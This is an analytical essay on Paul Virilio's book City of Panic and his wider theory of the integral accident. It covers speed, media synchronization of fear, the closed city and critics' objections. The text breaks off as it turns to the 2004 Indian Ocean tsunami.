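# Paul Virilio's City of Panic (2004): fear, media and the city as catastrophe

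## Virilio's theory of the accident before 2004

*City of Panic* is a collection of six essays by the French urbanist Paul Virilio (1932–2018), published in French in 2004 as *Ville panique* and in Julie Rose's English translation in 2005. Virilio argues that the great city has become the main target of war and terror, and that live media can make a whole population feel the same fear at the same moment. Both claims rest on ideas about speed, screens and technological failure that he had been developing since the 1970s.

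Virilio traced much of his thinking to his childhood. He came from Paris, the son of a Breton mother and an Italian communist father, and spent the war as an evacuee in the port of Nantes. *Remembering Paul Virilio*, by his interviewer John Armitage, quotes his recollection of hearing one morning in 1940 that the Germans had reached Orléans. By noon their trucks were rolling through Nantes. Then Allied planes bombed the city. In the interview *Paul Virilio*, he told Caroline Dumoucel that his family lay in the fields during raids because people sheltering in cellars drowned when the water pipes burst. He remembered how odd it was to live among enemies while his friends were in the bombers. He also remembered that a boy can deal with his own fear by hitting back or running away, but that neither helps when his parents are terrified and everyone around him is screaming. He was speaking decades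 later, so his long-settled theories may have partly shaped the memory.

After the war he made stained glass, for a time with Matisse, and attended the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's lectures at the Sorbonne. He studied the German bunkers on the Atlantic coast and, with the architect Claude Parent, built a church at Nevers that looks like a bunker. Although he had no training as an architect, the students of the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris chose him as a professor after the revolt of May 1968, and he later directed the school. He was a practising Christian. Armitage reports in *Beyond Postmodernism* that Virilio disliked sociology and called himself a "critic of the art of technology", which affects how much proof readers should expect from him.

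### Speed and the loss of place

Virilio studied speed as a force in war, politics and society, and called this study dromology, from *dromos*, the Greek word for a race. In *Virilio, War, and Technology*, Douglas Kellner dates Virilio's first sustained attempt at it to *Speed and Politics* (1977), which covers topics ranging from warfare and transport to the economy and daily life in cities.

The history of fortified towns illustrates this approach. In Armitage's summary, Virilio treats the feudal town as a machine for controlling movement, with walls that kept armies out and regulated the people inside. As weapons became faster and easier to move, walls stopped protecting anyone, wars of manoeuvre replaced sieges, and rulers lost some control over people's movement. Virilio explained the passage from feudalism to capitalism by weapons, territory and speed, whereas Marx had explained it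 by economics. He did not reject economics, and asked for a political economy of speed alongside that of wealth, but artillery is still a narrow basis for explaining such a large historical change.

By the 1980s, the fastest thing in Virilio's account was the electronic signal. Signals travel at or near the speed of light, so they cross the globe in a fraction of a second and cannot get much faster. Virilio called this instant transmission "real time" and argued in *The Overexposed City* (1984) that it overrode physical distance and place. *The Blackwell City Reader* reprinted the essay in 2002.

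The essay contrasts the walled town with the modern metropolis. A walled town has a clear inside and outside, and strangers enter through a gate that can be shut. The metropolis has no such gate. Its nearest equivalent is the airport, where fear of hijackers led to cameras and detectors in the passages, and Virilio notes that the French installed the same magnetic doorways in their maximum-security prison blocks. Screens change the city's boundaries more than checkpoints do. Walls separate people by making it slow or difficult to reach one another, and a live image removes the delay even when the wall still stands. When Ted Turner launched the news channel CNN in 1980, he turned his subscribers' living rooms into what Virilio calls "a kind of global broadcast studio for world events". Viewers could follow distant events without leaving home, so the difference between near and far lost its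 former importance.

In *New Media, The Information Bomb, and The Overexposed City*, Armitage (2022) stresses that the electronic city absorbs the older one like a blotting pad, rather than simply coming after it. Buildings, streets and thresholds remain, but they no longer determine who can see or address whom.

This holds up well as a description of live television, but not as a forecast about cities. Virilio took the shrinking of American cities (St Louis had lost 27 per cent of its people in a decade, New York 10 per cent) as the first sign of an exodus that would reach every developed country. But New York had more inhabitants in 2000 than in 1970, and people went on paying a great deal to live near one another, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which nearness has lost its meaning.

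### From the shipwreck to the integral accident

Virilio uses "accident" as a technical term taken from Aristotle, for whom a thing's substance is what it necessarily is, and an accident is something that happens to it. Virilio told Dumoucel that a mountain is a substance and the earthquake is the event. An accident in this sense need not be bad, and he counted love at first sight and winning the lottery as happy accidents.

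Virilio starts from the claim that each technology creates its own kind of failure. *The Museum of Accidents*, an essay he published in 1986 for the opening of the science museum at La Villette in Paris, gives the standard examples: whoever invented the ship invented the shipwreck, and the locomotive brought the derailment. Nobody could die by electrocution before electricity. Stated this way, the claim is close to a truism, and Virilio himself complained of having to repeat something so obvious.

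He also complains that engineers, museums and governments show the machine and hide the failure, although the failure is just as much a product of the invention. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had exploded that January in front of a huge television audience. He blames NASA's complacency about risks it could have estimated. Weapons, he observes, reverse the usual order, because the designer of a shell wants the disaster and the shell is only a cumbersome way of delivering it.

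The second step in Virilio's theory is that ships, trains and planes fail in one place, so the harm is terrible for the people there but limited for everyone else, and people outside the wreck can respond. Mark Featherstone, in *Speed and Violence*, discusses Virilio's examples of safeguards that grew out of accidents, including the block system, which keeps two trains from being on the same stretch of track at once, and the SOS call, which Virilio linked to the Titanic.

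*City of Panic* builds on the third step, the idea that a failure in a network connecting everyone at the speed of light need not stay local. In a 1995 article for *Le Monde diplomatique*, excerpted in Elon University's database of early internet predictions, Virilio wrote that the globalization of telecommunications would bring "a generalized kind of accident". He said nobody had seen one yet, but that talk of a "financial bubble" hinted at what it might look like. He later more often called it the integral accident, a failure that spreads through connected systems everywhere at once.

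A derailment and a market crash illustrate the contrast. Suppose a train derails outside Lyon. The wreck lies at a known point on the line, the casualties are the people aboard or beside the track, and a signaller can stop the next train. Investigators can inspect the site. Armitage cites the stock-market crash of October 1987 as an integral accident and attributes it to the failure of automated program trading, in which computers place orders according to preset rules. If enough of those rules trigger sales when prices fall, the first fall causes sales that push prices lower and set off more sales. Traders in other cities see the figures almost immediately and sell too. There is no wreck to inspect, and each participant who sells to avoid losses adds to the damage.

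The crash is a good example, but it doesn't fit Virilio's theory exactly. It spread around the world over a day or so, as each exchange opened, and economists still dispute how much of it the computers caused. But it does show a failure spreading through the same connections that make the system useful. That makes it different from a derailment, even if "everywhere at once" is an exaggeration.

### The information bomb

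Virilio gave the same worry a more lurid name, the information bomb, meaning the destructive potential of instant worldwide communication. He credited the idea to Albert Einstein, telling Louise Wilson in *Cyberwar, God And Television* (1994) that Einstein had spoken of three bombs: the atomic, the digital and the demographic. The analogy behind the digital bomb appears in the 1995 article, where he wrote that real-time interaction would be to information what radioactivity is to energy, and that this time society itself would disintegrate. He cited mass unemployment and the relocation of firms as early signs.

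Armitage reports that Virilio did not regard this as a mere metaphor, but it works better as one. Radioactive decay needs no interaction, since an unstable atom decays regardless of the atoms around it. A market panic or a rumour more closely resembles the chain reaction inside a bomb, where each split atom releases particles that split others. Read that way, the information bomb and the integral accident express the same idea of responses setting off further responses before anyone can step in.

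He also concluded that the information bomb would require a "societal" deterrence of its own, just as nuclear weapons had forced governments to invent deterrence. It is hard to know what that would be, because nuclear deterrence relies on a state's fear of retaliation, and nobody controls a cascade of messages.

Virilio also extended the idea to nearly everything he disliked, which left it too broad to predict much about any one thing. In *The Theorist of Speed*, his 2000 review of *The Information Bomb*, Armitage found that Virilio had stretched the term to cover mobile phones, zero-hours contracts, advertising in art, data banks, pornography and the mapping of the genome. He admired the book but called its tone often manic and its evidence capricious.

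### Putting accidents on show

Virilio's practical proposal was a museum of accidents, and in the 1986 essay he gave its purpose as "exposing the accident in order not to be exposed to it." His model was the simulator, which lets a pilot experience an engine failure before a real one occurs. The essay ends by claiming that the museum already exists in the form of television.

Sixteen years later he tried to build a different one with the exhibition *Ce qui arrive* (roughly "what happens", though also "what is coming"). Leanne Sacramone curated it, and it ran at the Fondation Cartier in Paris from 29 November 2002 to 30 March 2003. The museum's page, *Unknown Quantity*, uses the English title and describes the theme as the increase in accidents that human inventions indirectly cause. The book of the show has more than 300 illustrations, according to PopMatters' review *Unknown Quantity by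 Paul Virilio*, with news photographs of wrecked trains, planes and buildings set among artworks from three centuries. Most of the pictures contain no people. The reviewer thought the news moves from one disaster to the next too quickly for people to think, and that the book's still pictures were meant to give them time.

Virilio's catalogue essay, which reuses the title *The Museum of Accidents* and was reprinted in a journal in 2006, sets a much larger aim. He wanted a laboratory of cataclysms to avoid "an integral accident on a planetary scale". He argued that television could no longer serve this purpose because live coverage had turned catastrophe into a spectacle and caused what he called the synchronization of emotions, a theme he returned to in *City of Panic*. As evidence that industrial societies were manufacturing danger, he cited analysts at the reinsurer Swiss Re, who had found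 that man-made disasters caused 70 per cent of damage, a reversal of the pattern of the 1990s. He called this "Proof, if proof were needed", but the evidence is weak because the survey counted only disasters that cost more than 35 million dollars, and such a count depends heavily on how much expensive property is in the affected area.

In 1986 Virilio warned that displaying the aftermath of disasters would feed morbid curiosity and a new romanticism of ruins. He wanted to show the process of failure as it unfolds. The exhibition did include film and video, but a book full of wreckage is very close to what he had warned against. Joseph Nechvatal, reviewing *Ce qui arrive*, called its claim of responsibility to future generations "fraudulent" and Virilio a reactionary technophobe. The description of Virilio is too strong, since he told Dumoucel that he had never wanted to go back to the past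 and that he objected to the propaganda of progress. Nechvatal's criticism of the claim has some force, because visitors to the gallery learn what a crash looks like but not necessarily how to prevent one.

Steve Redhead, who edited *The Paul Virilio Reader*, made a similar criticism more sympathetically. He agreed with Virilio that failure is built into new technologies, and thought he was right to ask what happens when an accident is no longer local. But he found the theory too general to give much help to anyone studying a particular breakdown, closer to poetics than to physics, and marked by a ghoulish fascination with disaster. He also worried that Virilio often blurred the distinction between accidents and attacks. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were deliberate, and calling the whole event an accident does not help an investigator find out which systems failed to stop them, whether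 intelligence, airport security, the airlines or air defence.

The term "integral accident" is similarly loose, more a suggestive label than a defined concept. In the mid-1990s Virilio meant an accident that happens to the whole world simultaneously. In the catalogue essay he meant one that gathers many disasters into a chain reaction, and he later told Dumoucel that stock-market crashes qualify "because they trigger other accidents". Paolo Fabbri's obituary, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, lists as examples the chemical leak at Seveso, the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the destruction of the Twin Towers. No single test fits all of these. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, but slowly, and nobody watched the reactor explode live. The towers fell in one district of one city, although images of the event spread around the world at once.

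Sean Cubitt's *Virilio and Total Thought* offers a kinder reading, in which the separate accidents of train, atom and computer become parts of a single catastrophe in the later books. Cubitt suspects a debt to the French writer Guy Debord, who in 1988 described rival forms of media spectacle merging into one "integrated" form. This reading may well match what Virilio intended, but it makes the idea impossible to test, because any disaster can then count as part of the single catastrophe. Virilio had announced a book called *The Integral Accident* that might have settled the matter, but he still had not written it when Dumoucel met him some fifteen years later.

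Armitage doubts that there is much to gain from asking whether Virilio's ideas are true, because he sees them as ethical and emotional responses to technology. This is too lenient. Whether a failure in one system brings down another is a factual question that people can answer by tracing the connections. The argument about panic depends on a different question, which is whether millions of people who watch the same collapse at the same moment have thereby suffered an accident themselves.

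## The 2004 book's case against the modern city

Éditions Galilée published the book in Paris as *Ville panique. Ailleurs commence ici*, as listed in Virilio's *L'administration de la peur* (2010). Iair Kon's Spanish translation (Buenos Aires, 2006) kept the subtitle, which means "elsewhere begins here", but Julie Rose's English translation dropped it. The English edition was the first book in the Culture Machine series, which its editor, Gary Hall, presented in *Culture Machine series/Virilio new book* (2005) as a response to a "return to empiricism" in the humanities. Virilio was a bold first choice for the series because he seldom offers data.

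The six essays have the English titles "Tabula Rasa", "Democracy of Emotion", "Kriegstrasse" (German for "war street"), "An Accident in Time", "Panicsville" and "The Twilight of Places". In *Ciudad Pánico. El afuera comienza aquí*, a review of the Spanish edition, Sebastián Van Den Dooren places them in the context of the attacks on New York and Madrid and the wars that followed in the East. Virilio probably wrote them over some time. In one passage he gives "last year" as the date of the composer Karlheinz Stockhausen's notorious remark that the New York attacks were the greatest work of art, so that passage dates from 2002.

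A fairly continuous argument about cities runs through the book's essays, though the reader has to assemble it. Virilio said that the book has no central thesis, and Van Den Dooren's first impression was that the essays lacked direction. But in a telephone interview in March 2005, Virilio told the journalist Pablo Rodríguez that the book's fundamental idea was that great cities were becoming more important than nation-states.

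### From the familiar street to the bombed city

Virilio's argument starts with a person walking home in a new district. At first the newcomer looks at everything, because any corner might be the right one, but after some weeks the same person gets home while thinking about dinner. Virilio calls this a kind of blindness, in which automatic recognition replaces clear vision. *La seguridad en Virilio y Auge* (Korstanje, 2011) quotes the passage from the Spanish edition. The resident now carries a mental map, and in Rose's English translation Virilio writes that "Paris is portable." According to Natalia Stengel's 2012 review, *Paul Virilio, 2006. Ciudad Pánico*, he thought that removing the street names and printed maps from Paris would not disturb Parisians' daily journeys.

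Virilio wrote that this map lit his steps better than the street lamps did, and that every citizen is an urban planner without knowing it. He compared the map with the network of surveillance cameras, which also shows the whole city but serves only the police.

The map works only while the streets stay where they are. In Van Den Dooren's summary, rebuilding a city, for instance after a war, can destroy the automatic recognition and drastically alter what Virilio calls visual thinking. Virilio had learned this as a boy in Nantes, where bombers flattened a shopping street the same day he had walked down it. Such a loss injures the people who knew the old street, but the injury ends with them because children who grow up in the rebuilt town form their own maps. Virilio doesn't seem to allow for this.

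He then turns to people who destroy streets on purpose. Baron Haussmann, who ran Paris for Napoleon III in the 1850s and 1860s, drove wide boulevards through the medieval city. His officials talked about hygiene, but Virilio argues that hygiene and security were hard to tell apart. The small streets were "nests of resistance", hard for cavalry and artillery to enter, and rebels had repeatedly blocked them with barricades. In a 2004 interview quoted by Van Den Dooren, Virilio said that Haussmann's planning was meant above all to get military force into the city. Marina Acosta, whose review is also called *Ciudad Pánico. El afuera comienza aquí*, adds that Virilio set the beauty of the new squares beside two other projects of the period, the Sainte-Anne asylum and the Santé prison.

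"Above all" is too strong, because Paris had also suffered repeated cholera epidemics and bad traffic, and developers stood to make a great deal of money. The boulevards also did not give the army quick control of the city. In 1871, government troops still needed a week of street fighting to retake it from the Commune. Virilio needs only the weaker claim that a government redesigned its capital partly because it saw its own inhabitants as an enemy, and that claim is sound.

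Aircraft made the streets matter less, because an army that can bomb a city does not have to enter it. By 1945 air forces were destroying whole districts in a night. The geographer Stephen Graham, in *Postmortem City*, cites a figure of more than 130,000 civilians killed in a few hours by the American firebombing of Tokyo that March, though the usual estimate is about 100,000. Virilio calls the theory behind such raids "aeropolitics". After Dresden, and especially after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wrote, it turned into a worldwide politics of nuclear terror, "with the anti-City strategy" underlying the balance between East and West. The phrase is translated from the Spanish edition, which Stengel quotes. It describes nuclear deterrence fairly well. Each side kept the peace partly by threatening the other's cities, so in a sense people in Moscow and Chicago were targets for forty years, although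 nobody attacked them.

Virilio treats the terrorism of the 1990s and 2000s as a continuation of this war on civilians by people without air forces. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 had no bombers, so they used airliners. He uses a strange image for this, in which the tower block replaces the hill and the fortress as a way of reaching the sky, and the jet is a tower that "has been motorised" and has left the ground.

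The continuity is real as far as the victims are concerned. But the threat of retaliation restrained governments that had cities of their own to lose, and it does little against a group with no city. Virilio concedes much of this difference when he calls the new terrorism anonymous. The order of events is also a problem for his argument. According to an account quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Cities and War*, the strategy of swaying public opinion through fear was already spreading around 1883, when the Fenians, who were Irish republicans, attacked Paddington station in London. The account attributes this to democracy, cheap newspapers and conditions in the modern city. Frightening a population is useful only if people can read about the attack and put pressure on their rulers. All of this was in place sixty years before Hiroshima, so urban terrorism can hardly have originated in the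 anti-city strategy, though terrorists may have learned from it.

### Metropolitics and the quarrel with the global city

Virilio tells a shorter history of power alongside this history of weapons. In his account, politics began in the city-state, then became geopolitics, the rivalry of nations over territory, and with globalization is becoming metropolitics, a politics centred on great cities. He had been moving towards this idea for twenty years. In *The Overexposed City*, he quoted a mayor of Philadelphia who said during the riots of the early 1960s that the frontiers of the state now passed inside the cities. Virilio compared these frontiers with the Berlin Wall and with the yellow band that separated Catholics from Protestants on certain streets in Belfast and Londonderry.

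Those examples show that a state's conflicts can take place inside a town, but not that the town has replaced the state. Events around the time of the book suggest that it hadn't. New York could not go to war in response to the attack of 2001, but the United States did, and in 2003 it invaded another state, whose capital fell to a national army.

The sociologist Saskia Sassen offers the more serious rival to Virilio's account of cities. In *The Global City* (1991), she argued that as fast communications let firms scatter their factories and offices around the world, those firms need more coordination than before. In her view, control becomes concentrated in a few places, above all New York, London and Tokyo, because the bankers, lawyers and accountants who supply this coordination gather there.

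Virilio rejected this in a conversation that Armitage (2009) published as *In the Cities of the Beyond*. He thought that urban economists were still studying the accumulation of wealth in a place, when acceleration had overtaken it. In his view, signals now moved so fast that being located in a city no longer mattered. He proposed replacing the global city with the "city-world", a single instant city covering the whole world. People carried it with them in the form of a mobile phone, as a snail carries its shell. He also expected the most valuable businesses and their research laboratories to leave the old centres, which he called "exurbanism".

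His other argument was about the size of cities. He said forecasters already expected New Delhi to reach 70 million inhabitants within fifty years, and he called the coming of such megalopolises "the absolute failure, the absolute end" of cities as people have known them.

The two arguments are difficult to reconcile. If nearness no longer matters, 70 million people have no obvious reason to crowd into Delhi. Virilio could reply that the poor arrive while the important firms leave, and he did limit his claim about the end of migration into cities to the advanced countries. But Sassen is more convincing on whether the firms really leave. Acceleration makes location more valuable for traders who deal in fractions of a second. They pay to put their computers in the same building as the exchange's, because at those speeds even a few kilometres of cable cost them money.

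Sassen's book would also have been more useful to Virilio than he acknowledged. In 2005 he said that metropolises now mattered more than states, and her account of how a few cities came to command a world economy is one of the best arguments for a claim like this. By 2009 he was saying that the geopolitical city was finished. He never seems to have explained how cities could be replacing nations and disappearing at the same time.

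### The closed city

According to Acosta, Virilio's essay "An Accident in Time" uses the word claustropolis for the closed and fearful city that he says is replacing the cosmopolis, the city open to strangers. She reports that the city closes further as residents push out foreigners, who seem to threaten their peace, and that metropolitics in this essay largely means restricting who may live in the city. Hall's announcement lists the physical signs as gated communities, wider surveillance and the sale of what used to be public.

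Virilio calls the accompanying state of mind "siege psychosis". In an ordinary siege, the townspeople know that the enemy is outside the wall and that the people inside are friends. Residents of Virilio's city can no longer make that distinction because, as he had long argued, instant communication removes the distance between here and elsewhere. They can feel besieged with no army in sight, and they start looking for the enemy among their neighbours. The authorities respond by trying to make every movement in the city visible to the police. Siege psychosis makes people more willing to accept what Virilio had earlier called endo-colonization, in which a state turns on its own population and treats it as it once treated colonies.

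Virilio draws here on Guy Debord and other French radicals of the 1960s, who had complained that modern planning and technology separate people while appearing to bring them together. He adds war to their complaint. He also describes the closing-in as a "test" of globalization and hopes it will be temporary. This makes the passage more useful than a flat prediction, because readers can ask themselves how they behave towards strangers on a train and reach a different answer from Virilio's.

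The model for the closed city is probably the bunker, which protects people by shutting them in. Pramod Nayar (2005) notes in a review of *Crepuscular Dawn* that Virilio considered the bunker the symbol of modern times. *L'Architecture d'Aujourd'hui* (2016), the French architecture magazine, reports his later forecast that the city, as the home of the rule of law, would vanish under a "tsunami" of panicked crowds on the move, and that even the walled enclaves of the rich would vanish too. He and Claude Parent had already complained in 1966, in their review *Architecture Principe*, that cities could not cope with the number of people arriving. The stranger who suffers from the closed city in the 2004 essays becomes part of a wave in the 2016 forecast, which is uncomfortably close to how a besieged resident would see strangers.

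Virilio expected private guards to police the closed city. In Van Den Dooren's summary, as the nation-state and the rule of law weaken, a police state replaces them and privatizes the police, as governments had already done with public companies and services. National armies would be next. Military privatization was well under way when the Spanish edition appeared, with private contractors guarding convoys and officials in Iraq. But most of them worked for the American government, which paid them from the largest military budget in the world. A strong state can also hire private force, and that calls for a different remedy than a weak state's loss of control over it.

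Other writers have taken the idea of the closed city much further. Steve Redhead turned it into "claustropolitanism", a general feeling of being shut in and wanting the planet to stop so that one can get off. *The claustropolitan society* (Brabazon and Lawrence, 2023) applies this to the pandemic lockdowns, arguing that they exposed a confinement that had been growing since at least the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Lockdowns do resemble the closed city, but they are weak evidence of anything peculiar to the metropolis, because public-health officials ordered them against a virus, applied them to villages too, and later lifted them. Brabazon and Lawrence also find the same condition in university management and the rise of Donald Trump, which leaves the concept with little connection to cities.

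### "Panicsville" and the greatest catastrophe

The essay that gives the French and Spanish editions their title is called "Panicsville" in English. Acosta says that it begins with fear, the basic ingredient of fantastic stories, which Virilio thought the fall of the Twin Towers had reawakened. His first frightened city was New York, followed by Baghdad during the invasion by the United States and its allies, and then Hong Kong and Beijing during the SARS epidemic of 2003. Virilio concludes that war has moved from the battlefield to places full of civilians, and that the huge modern city has become a citadel again or, in a phrase Korstanje quotes from the Spanish edition, "a target for all terrors, domestic or strategic".

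Virilio writes that panic cities show, better than any theory of chaos, that "the greatest catastrophe of the twentieth century has been the city", a sentence that reviewers remember and that Stengel quotes from the Spanish edition. Virilio evidently meant it, because Fabbri's obituary, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, attributes the same judgement to him about the "omnicities" of millions, which he expected people to abandon one day as peasants had once abandoned the land.

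The claim that the city is a catastrophe could mean two things. The modest version is that cities are where catastrophes strike, and it has plenty of support. In *2030*, an issue of the Dutch journal Open about an imaginary war in Amsterdam, Graham complains that histories of modern urban development tend to overlook how important cities still are as strategic sites in war. Virilio never overlooked this, and it is the best part of his account of the city. The ambitious version is that the city is itself the catastrophe, and to support it he would have to show that living together in such numbers causes the damage.

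New York and Baghdad support only the modest version of the argument. The hijackers chose the towers because of what they stood for and how many people were inside, and the coalition attacked Baghdad because it was Iraq's capital. Density put more people in danger in both places, but the hijackers and the coalition, more than the cities, were to blame for the attacks.

SARS is a better case for Virilio. The virus spread through hotels, hospitals and apartment towers, and more than 300 residents caught it at one Hong Kong estate, Amoy Gardens. Investigators suspected that faulty drains had carried infected droplets between flats. The building helped to cause the harm, as a ship makes a shipwreck possible, and people living in scattered farmhouses would not have had that outbreak. But the city also had the laboratories that identified the virus and the health officers who traced patients' contacts,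 and the epidemic was over within months. It killed about 300 people in Hong Kong, which made it a serious failure of a dense city but far from the century's greatest disaster.

The twentieth century had much stronger candidates for its greatest catastrophe than the city, and several of them were rural. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people around 1960, most of them peasants, while the government took grain from the villages to feed the towns. The worst battles of the First World War took place in fields. Virilio's theory of the accident also contradicts his claim that the city itself is the catastrophe. The theory holds that each invention brings its own failure, which makes sense only if the invention and the failure are different things, as a train is different from a derailment.

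Olivier Mongin, a French essayist on cities, raised a related objection in a book titled *La condición urbana* in Spanish. Van Den Dooren mentions it only in a footnote, where Mongin calls Virilio an apocalyptic sceptic who sees only formless chaos in the city. That description is fair to "Panicsville" but less so to "Tabula Rasa", where the man crossing Paris from memory is plainly at home. Virilio knew what a good city was like, but he doesn't explain why so many people who moved to large cities in the twentieth century chose to stay when they had a village to go back to.

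Korstanje also finds Virilio apocalyptic and "audacious", and objects that philosophy should explain things rather than foretell them. His more interesting objection is to the view, which he takes Virilio to hold, that the anonymity of great cities encourages fear. Korstanje argues the opposite. He reasons that people fear for what they are attached to, so those with nothing to lose are not afraid, and a place where social ties have faded into indifference should be calmer than a close community. This seems only half right. A commuter in Hong Kong during the 2003 SARS outbreak could be indifferent to everyone in the carriage and still be frightened when one of them coughed, because he was attached to his own life and his family, and not knowing the person who coughed made the fear worse.

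Korstanje makes a stronger point against both Virilio and the anthropologist Marc Augé, who had described airports and bus stations as "non-places", without identity or history. Homeless and unemployed people go to such places for protection. Korstanje thinks it is dangerous to describe these places as empty of human ties, because that can easily lead to treating the people inside as having no rights. Virilio's account of a panic-stricken metropolis leaves out these people, for whom a lit and crowded station may be the safest place in the city.

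## How shared images are said to produce panic, 2002 to 2010

Virilio's second argument in *City of Panic* is about what people in these frightened cities see on their screens. He had rehearsed it in 2002, a year after the attacks on New York, in a videoconference with the media theorist Derrick de Kerckhove for Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz. In the published conversation, Virilio said that the industrial revolution had standardized products and opinions, whereas the information revolution synchronizes them. He called this synchronization a tyranny that even Orwell had not foreseen.

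In 1900 a popular daily newspaper printed the same article a million times, but one reader saw it at breakfast and another on the way home, after a colleague had already told him it was nonsense. Live television shows all its viewers the same thing at the same moment. Virilio granted that the new technologies had benefits, but thought they concealed an "absolute accident", namely "the perfect synchronization of the opinions, and emotions, of the world".

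Virilio's contrast between standardizing and synchronizing is less sharp than he made it, because radio had already done much of the synchronizing. He remembered how quickly radio became a weapon in 1940, and families listening to a war bulletin heard it at the same moment as their neighbours. Television added pictures and satellites added reach. Those changes matter a good deal, but it is hard to find a point where standardizing gave way to synchronizing.

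De Kerckhove told Virilio that rebelling against globalization was like rebelling against a tidal wave. Virilio answered that he didn't object to nations talking to one another, only to the globalization of time. They also interpreted the broadcast of the September 11 attacks differently. For Virilio it was a synchronized shock, because the first plane had brought the cameras and the world was watching when the second struck. De Kerckhove compared the interval between the planes, which he put at twenty minutes, to the scene in a Greek tragedy where a character recognizes what is really going on. He thought Americans had been given a chance to understand their situation and had refused it.

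De Kerckhove thought a live image can start people thinking, and what they do next depends on them and their leaders. He added that after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, President Clinton had kept the media from dwelling on it. Live news channels already existed, but no worldwide panic followed. That bomb did far less damage, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an event's size and broadcasters' choices matter as well as the speed of the signal. Virilio had ruled this out by insisting that the media were not the problem.

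### Democracy of emotion

In "Democracy of Emotion", the book's second essay, Virilio applied the idea of synchronization to politics. Acosta reports that he describes one kind of democracy replacing another. Voters once relied on parties to represent them, then media-shaped public opinion became more important than the parties, and now shared emotion is displacing opinion. Political representation gives way to the mere presentation of events. A member of parliament has time to hear evidence about a bombing before voting on a law, whereas a viewer is shown only the bombing itself.

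Virilio's model for the new politics is the television preacher, who moves a huge audience at once. In Van Den Dooren's summary, politicians will make citizens' fears their main theme, and the result is a "dictatorship of the short term". Each viewer undergoes the same conditioning alone and at the same instant, which Virilio calls mass individualism.

Virilio argues, roughly, that a live image reaches everyone at once and leaves no time to reflect, so people react by reflex. Because they have all seen the same image, they share the same feeling, which is mostly fear. In his account, governments and attackers notice this and learn to produce such images on purpose.

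Virilio gives reasons for the beginning and end of this chain but mostly asserts the middle. The attacks of 2001 showed that a large part of the world could watch one event live. He also argues that speed leaves no time for thought. His best examples are in *L'administration de la peur* (2010), a book-length interview with Bertrand Richard. He recalls that missiles in Cold War Europe stood so close together that only computers could have reacted to an attack in time, and that share trading had passed to machines because no human could keep up.

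But a television viewer, unlike a radar officer with minutes to act, has no deadline. Someone who watches a tower fall can be horrified and form an opinion days later. Even where the deadline is real, people can sometimes restore the delay. Virilio says that the elder George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev set up procedures to stop radar from launching a nuclear strike without a human decision, and the New York Stock Exchange introduced automatic trading halts after the crash of 1987.

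Virilio gives no argument for the step from lack of time to "conditioned reflex". A reflex of that kind normally takes repeated training, as with Pavlov's dogs, and he doesn't say who has trained the viewers or to do what. He also asserts that one image produces one feeling, but in 2001 the same footage caused grief in New York, dread in cities where people thought they might be attacked next, and celebrations in a few places. He needed to explain why fear should prevail over anger, pity or boredom, but he seems to have treated this as obvious.

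### The Ministry of Fear

Virilio is more convincing when he describes how people use fear deliberately. Van Den Dooren reports his claim that weapons of mass communication now matter more than weapons of mass destruction, because pictures travel around the world faster than any physical damage. The television screen replaces the front line, and civilians become the real target, because they are the ones watching and the purpose of such a war is to produce an emotion.

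Virilio expects a "Ministry of Fear" to replace the war ministry and rule from satellites and dish antennas. The war ministry suited the old kind of war, with its battlefields and patriotic duty. He later said he took the name from Graham Greene's novel of the London Blitz, in which Nazi agents pass as ordinary Londoners. Van Den Dooren points out that the idea is older than the 2004 book, since Virilio had written of a "Ministry of Terror" in 1976.

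The 2001 hijackers fit this account well. They could not directly threaten most of the people who saw the towers fall, but broadcasters carried the threat to those viewers. Governments fit it too, though less neatly. Virilio thought a preventive war with no definite objective was lost in advance but could still serve a government by keeping its own people afraid. In March 2002 the Bush administration introduced a colour-coded scale of terror alerts, which let it adjust public fear without showing a picture of anything. The philosopher Brian Massumi observes in *Fear (The spectrum said)* that the country had moved between yellow and orange ever since.

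Yet mass communication is not more powerful than force. In April 2003 Iraq's information minister told television cameras that there were no American troops in Baghdad, while American tanks were already in the city. His broadcasts reached the whole world at once but did not change the outcome. Two months earlier, several million people in hundreds of cities had responded to months of government warnings about Iraqi weapons by marching on the same day against the coming invasion.

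According to Acosta, Virilio writes in his essay "Kriegstrasse" that viewers used to a bombardment of news become indifferent to the horror of war, and that only stronger excitement can rouse them. This is plausible. The American government scrapped its colour-coded terror alerts in 2011, after a review found that the public had lost confidence in them. But if repetition numbs people, a constant supply of frightening images should produce less panic over time. Virilio could reply that attackers will then look for something worse, but that would explain occasional shocks better than a permanent state of fear.

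### The accident in time

Virilio connects this to the integral accident, a failure that does not stay local. In the catalogue of his 2002 exhibition, he wrote that a society which favours the present over the past and future "also privileges the accident". He develops the idea in *City of Panic*, where one essay is titled "An Accident in Time". In another, according to Acosta, he describes an accident that has happened to time itself.

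An accident in time is the loss of the interval between an event and the response to it. That interval used to give people some protection, because a rumour that took a week to arrive might be corrected on the way. Without it, Virilio thinks, people live in a continuous present and meet each shock with neither memory nor a plan, and they experience this loss as panic.

The analogy leaves out how people affect one another, though. Max Weber observed that people who put up umbrellas when it starts to rain are acting alike but not responding to one another. Similarly, when a million viewers take fright at the same picture, their fear has a common cause but hasn't spread between them. It becomes a spreading failure only if their actions give other people a new reason to be afraid, for instance by emptying the petrol stations. Virilio's mass individualism makes this harder to see, because it describes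 isolated people receiving a signal and leaves out what they do to each other afterwards.

Virilio also claims, in a passage that Stengel quotes from the Spanish edition, that terrorists, artists and activists all now seek to create "the accident more than the event". By this he means breaking the chain of cause and effect that makes an ordinary day feel normal. He thought Stockhausen had been right in that sense, "and only in that sense", to call the New York attacks a work of art.

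This is partly accurate as a description of method. A bomb on a commuter train and a performance staged without warning in a station both depend on passengers expecting nothing unusual. But passengers can walk away from the performance. Virilio's word "accident" also describes only how the attack feels to its victims, and leaves out the person who may have planned it for months.

### The Indian Ocean tsunami

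On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The preface to the English version of "Democracy of Emotion", published the following year, treated the disaster as a test case for Virilio. It is a good test because his book had already come out in France, and because no attacker or machine had caused the tsunami, so any worldwide panic would have come from the coverage.

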